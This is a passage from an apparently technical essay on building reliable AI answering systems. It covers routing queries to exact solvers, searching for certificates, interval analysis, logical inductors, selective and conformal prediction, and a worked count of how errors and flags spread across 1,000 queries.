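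Queries in ordinary language are riskier because a person or program must first translate them into a formal language. *SatIR* (2026), which matches patients to clinical trials, translates each trial's requirements into logic. A translation can be consistent and correctly formatted but still misstate the requirement, for instance by reversing it or leaving out a qualifier, so the system adds a separate, inexact check of meaning. *VeriTrans* (2026) uses a round-trip check, also inexact, that compares the formal version with the original wording and lets the designer choose how strict the comparison is.

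### One kind of question at a time

Bastounis and colleagues suggest building up step 1 gradually. They would divide the possible queries Ω into subdomains, each with its own prompt:

$$\Omega = \Omega_{1} \cup \Omega_{2} \cup \dots \cup \Omega_{m}.$$

Each subdomain gets a solver that either answers correctly or returns "I don't know". For example, a developer could connect a chatbot to a solver for the two-treatment dosage problem. If the prompt states that a question is of this kind, the chatbot passes it to the solver and never answers it wrongly. The chatbot is as unreliable as before on all other questions. The developer can add a solver for another subdomain without affecting the first.

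The guarantee depends on the prompt describing the problem correctly. If a patient's treatments interact but the prompt presents the case as an ordinary two-rate problem, the solver will solve that problem correctly without accounting for the interaction. It can reject input in the wrong format, but it can't detect that the interaction was left out.

*Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a router that chooses the subdomain itself and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The router replaces each word and symbol in a query with one of 12 types, such as number, operator or rule keyword, and passes the result to finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence once from left to right. The automata had learned to recognise arithmetic, algebra and logic puzzles from 40 labelled examples and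 from a small language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about other examples. Recognised queries go to exact solvers, and the language model handles the rest, mostly word problems.

On 100 new queries, the router always chose the right solver, and the final answers were right 98.3% of the time. When the same language model chose among the same solvers itself, the answers were right 58.7% of the time. About half of that gap comes from a higher token limit for word problems, since accuracy with the router was only 78.0% when the model could write 30 tokens instead of 512.

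The routing task was easy because the four kinds of query look very different and nobody tried to fool the router with unusual wording. Hand-written rules also sorted all 100 queries correctly. One of the exact solvers answers "no" to any claim it can't derive from the listed facts, which is correct only if the list is complete. The list is complete by convention in these puzzles, but elsewhere the answer should state that assumption.

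### Searching for a certificate

Step 2 is for questions that none of the system's exact methods covers. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program for one such class, questions about whether one equation about an operation ⋄ implies another. The operation combines any two elements of a set into an element of the same set. For example, x ⋄ x = x doesn't imply x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. If a ⋄ b is always a on the set {0, 1}, the first equation holds, but 0 ⋄ 1 is 0 and 1 ⋄ 0 is 1. No program can answer every question of this kind.

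Rózsa alternates between looking for a proof and a counterexample, starting with the quickest searches, and converts whatever it finds into Lean code. It settled 199 of the 200 questions in an official competition. Of 821 harder questions, it settled 147 and left 674 undecided. In Kissas's own runs, Lean accepted every certificate the program submitted.

The program had an hour for the one unsettled competition question, but in Kissas's rerun every search reached its own limits and stopped within minutes. The label "not settled in one hour" would have wrongly suggested that time ran out. The label should instead include the limits that ended the searches.

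Some systems use a learned judge where exact checking isn't possible. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) checks scientific solutions step by step. Its exact checker handles arithmetic and algebra but returns "Unverified" for steps such as a geometric insight, which a trained model then scores. *Position* (2026) objects to relying on such judges because even strong ones accept some false answers. The three-step design should therefore flag any answer that only a learned judge has approved.

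### What to return when the budget runs out

A system could answer a bounded version of the question, such as whether the Goldbach program stops for any n up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The bounded answer is exact, but it can mislead about the original question. For 819 of Kissas's 821 harder questions, the first equation implies the second on every finite set but not on some infinite set. "No counterexample with up to N elements" is then true for every N, yet the answer to the original question is no. The system should therefore label the answer with its bound and not present it as strong evidence about the unbounded case.

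Another option is a program analysis that may raise false alarms but misses no error of its kind. Consider this program:

```
x = any whole number from -5 to 5
a = 100 / (x + 6)
b = 100 / (x*x + 1)
```

An interval analysis computes a range for each expression without running the program. The value of x + 6 lies between 1 and 11, so the first division is safe. For x·x, a simple analysis multiplies the two ranges as if the factors could differ, which gives −25 to 25. Adding 1 gives −24 to 26, which includes 0, so the analysis flags a possible division by zero.

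The warning is a false alarm, because x·x + 1 is never below 1. But the computed range always contains every value the expression can take, so a division without a warning is safe. When a loop might run any number of times, the analysis widens the ranges until they stop changing, to infinity if necessary, so it always finishes. Since no program can decide this kind of question exactly, such an analysis must raise false alarms on infinitely many programs.

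*SatIR* is also designed to err toward including too many patients. If it repeatedly fails to translate a trial requirement, it can weaken or skip that requirement and record that it did so. Since a patient has to meet all the requirements, skipping one can add unsuitable patients to the list but can't remove a suitable one.

For questions about what a script will do, blocking a harmful action may be better than predicting it. Amer and colleagues consider a monitor that sees each action just before it happens and can block it. They prove that such a monitor can exactly enforce a rule if and only if a program can decide whether any sequence of actions breaks the rule. "Never delete a file" meets this condition, even though no program can predict for every script whether it will delete one. A system asked whether a script is safe could therefore answer "not settled" and offer to run it with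 deletion blocked.

### Probabilities for unsettled statements

The remaining kind of approximation is a probability, which is harder to define for mathematics than for coin tosses. In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms would have to be certain of the digit even before calculating it.

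*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of reasonable probabilities for statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In an imagined market, a share in each statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the system sets a price for each share, which is the probability it assigns to the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more theorems. Traders buy and sell at the system's prices, using strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time. The system is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

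Suppose the system kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grew. If a tenth of these statements are true, a trader could sell the shares and earn an average of 20 cents on each. So the price must approach 10 cents, unless the traders can find a pattern in the digits. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute behind the theory, gives the example of a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. A logical inductor learns to give the new conjectures a high probability long before it can verify them.

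Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for computing such prices, and prove three results about halting. Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of machines, one for each day n:

- If all the machines halt, the probability on day n that machine n halts tends to 1, even if the machines take far too long to run.
- If the system's axioms prove that none of them halts, this probability tends to 0.
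- If none of them halts but the axioms can't prove it, the probability that machine n halts within f(n) steps still tends to 0, for any computable function f.

If ZF is consistent, a logical inductor that uses the ZF axioms learns to expect that the 215-state machine will outlast any computable step limit, but its probability that the machine *ever* halts doesn't tend to 0. If it did, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, collecting more and more shares without ever risking more than $1 in total. ZF never rules out that the machine halts, so each share might still pay $1. The theory counts this as unlimited profit, which a logical inductor must prevent.

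A logical inductor can also handle statements like the one that defeats `halts`, such as "the price of this statement on day n will be below 80 cents". A price below 80 cents makes the statement true, and any other price makes it false. As n grows, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can profit by predicting which side it will fall on.

The guarantee for logical inductors holds only in the long run, so it doesn't make the probability attached to an answer today reliable. A logical inductor still meets the definition if its prices are replaced with nonsense on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities. A language model that writes "80% likely" doesn't have even this long-run guarantee, so someone has to measure how often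 such guesses are right.

### Measuring the error of a guess

In *selective prediction*, a system gives each query a risk score r(x) and answers only if the score is at most some threshold τ. *Coverage* is the share of queries it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers:

$$R(\tau) = \Pr[\text{answer is wrong} \mid r(x) \le \tau].$$

The system can use a model's verdict on its own answer as the score, though Phalod found that this worked much better on some questions than on others.

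Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold in *SHIFT-JEV* by testing it on questions with known answers. They start with a strict threshold and relax it for as long as they can show, with 90% confidence, that the error rate is below 10%. Showing this takes at least 22 answers, even if all of them are correct, because if the true error rate were 10%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be $0.9^n$, which first falls below 10% at n = 22.

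*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose we have 99 test questions with known answers. For each question, we compute a misfit score for the correct answer, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. We use the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new question, we return every option whose misfit score is no higher than the cutoff. The score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 ranks, so the set has at least a 90% chance of containing that answer.

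That argument requires the 100 questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes this as the method's single assumption. The 90% is also an average over questions. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee it for each question.

A guarantee that a system's sets of options usually contain the right answer also doesn't ensure that its answers are usually right, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) points out. Suppose a system answers only when its set has a single option. Of 1,000 sets, 900 contain the right answer, and 200 have a single option. If all 100 sets without the right answer are among those 200, the guarantee holds but half of the system's answers are wrong.

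An *out-of-domain query* is one outside the class for which a system's method or measured accuracy holds. Saeed and colleagues tested small models on such queries, including new topics and altered lists of options. Selective risk exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with their learned risk score and a tested threshold, and in 9 to 14 with the single-option conformal rule. Detecting unfamiliar queries and applying a stricter threshold to them made little difference. Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for kinds of change the system hasn't seen. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for a new domain by giving more weight to similar test questions, but it needs a large enough sample of queries from that domain.

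The error rate in step 3 is also hard to measure, because test questions need known answers and the queries that reach this step are those the system failed to settle. A developer could test the guesses on programs that a ten-minute search fails to settle but a ten-hour search settles. The measured error rate would apply to programs of that sort, but it could be quite wrong for programs that nobody has settled. For those, the label should give the error rate as unknown.

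### Following 1,000 queries

Suppose 1,000 people each send the system one query. An exact method exists for 600 of the queries but not for the other 400. The rates below are invented, and we assume that every mistranslated query gets a wrong answer.

Of the 600 queries with an exact method, the system mistranslates 2%, or 12, so the exact method answers the wrong question. The form test misses another 3%, or 18, which go on to step 2. The exact method answers the other 570 correctly. Of the 400 harder queries, the system mistakes 2%, or 8, for easy ones and answers them wrongly. The other 392 go on to step 2.

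The search therefore receives 410 queries. It finds a valid certificate for 200 of them, but 4 of these certificates (2%) prove something other than what the person asked. The remaining 210 queries get flagged approximations, 20% of which are wrong.

| Path | Queries | Right | Wrong | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method, correct translation | 570 | 570 | 0 | No |
| Exact method, wrong translation | 20 | 0 | 20 | No |
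| Search with certificate | 200 | 196 | 4 | No |
| Approximation | 210 | 168 | 42 | Yes |
| Total | 1,000 | 934 | 66 | |

So 24 of the 790 unflagged answers, about 3%, are wrong. All 24 errors come from translation, and undecidability adds only to the flagged answers.

More computing power won't remove these 24 errors. Suppose a larger budget lets the search settle 100 of the 210 remaining queries. At the same error rates, the total number of wrong answers falls from 66 to 48, but the number of unflagged wrong answers rises from 24 to 26, because 2 of the 100 new certificates prove the wrong statement.

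### Errors in the router and too many flags

One objection to the design is that the router also makes mistakes, and the count supports it. A round-trip check can catch some of them. Suppose it catches 18 of the 24 mistranslations but also rejects 5% of the 766 correct translations in steps 1 and 2, or about 38. If the system flags every rejected answer, unflagged errors fall from 24 to 6 and flags rise from 210 to 266. The check is worthwhile if one unflagged error does more harm than about three extra flags.

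Asking the user may be better than adding a flag. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of an assistant that isn't sure whom to call and asks, "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" A router could restate its formal question in plain words and ask whether that is what the user meant. This helps only if the user reads the restatement carefully.

People may also learn to ignore flags, especially when four out of five flagged answers are right, as in the earlier count. Labels with specific error rates would help. Suppose 140 of the 210 approximations have an error rate of 5% and the other 70 have an error rate of 50%, which again makes 42 errors. Someone with time to check 70 flagged answers would find about 14 errors if the labels were all the same, but about 35 if the labels showed which answers had the 50% error rate.

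Detailed labels might also make people trust an answer too much. *SafeGenChat*, by Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes a chatbot for questions about HIV that chooses between a generated reply, a verified answer and a refusal, depending on the estimated risk. The paper cites a 2025 study in which citations, even random ones, made people trust a chatbot's answers more. A label that mentions 4 × 10¹⁸ checked cases could have a similar effect.

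Flags are useful only if the system or a person acts on them. An early version of the Raspberry Pi router accurately flagged answers that were likely to be wrong, but its accuracy stayed at 70.7% because the router did nothing further with them. Accuracy rose when Sadhu and colleagues added a logic solver and gave the model more tokens for word problems.

A system could avoid all unflagged errors by flagging everything, so its developers should report the share of answers it flags along with the error rate of the rest. Both figures depend on the queries. For example, Rózsa left 0.5% of the competition questions undecided and 82% of the harder set. Amer and colleagues warn that excessive caution can also do harm, because withholding acceptable information can hide a danger or a remedy. They recommend that developers state which errors they tolerate, how often, and under what conditions of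 use.

Routing isn't worthwhile for some queries. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) advises against translation and solving when a small model already answers reliably in one call. If a model gets 99.5% of one kind of query right by itself, a translator that mistranslates 2% of them would make the system less accurate, even with a perfect solver.
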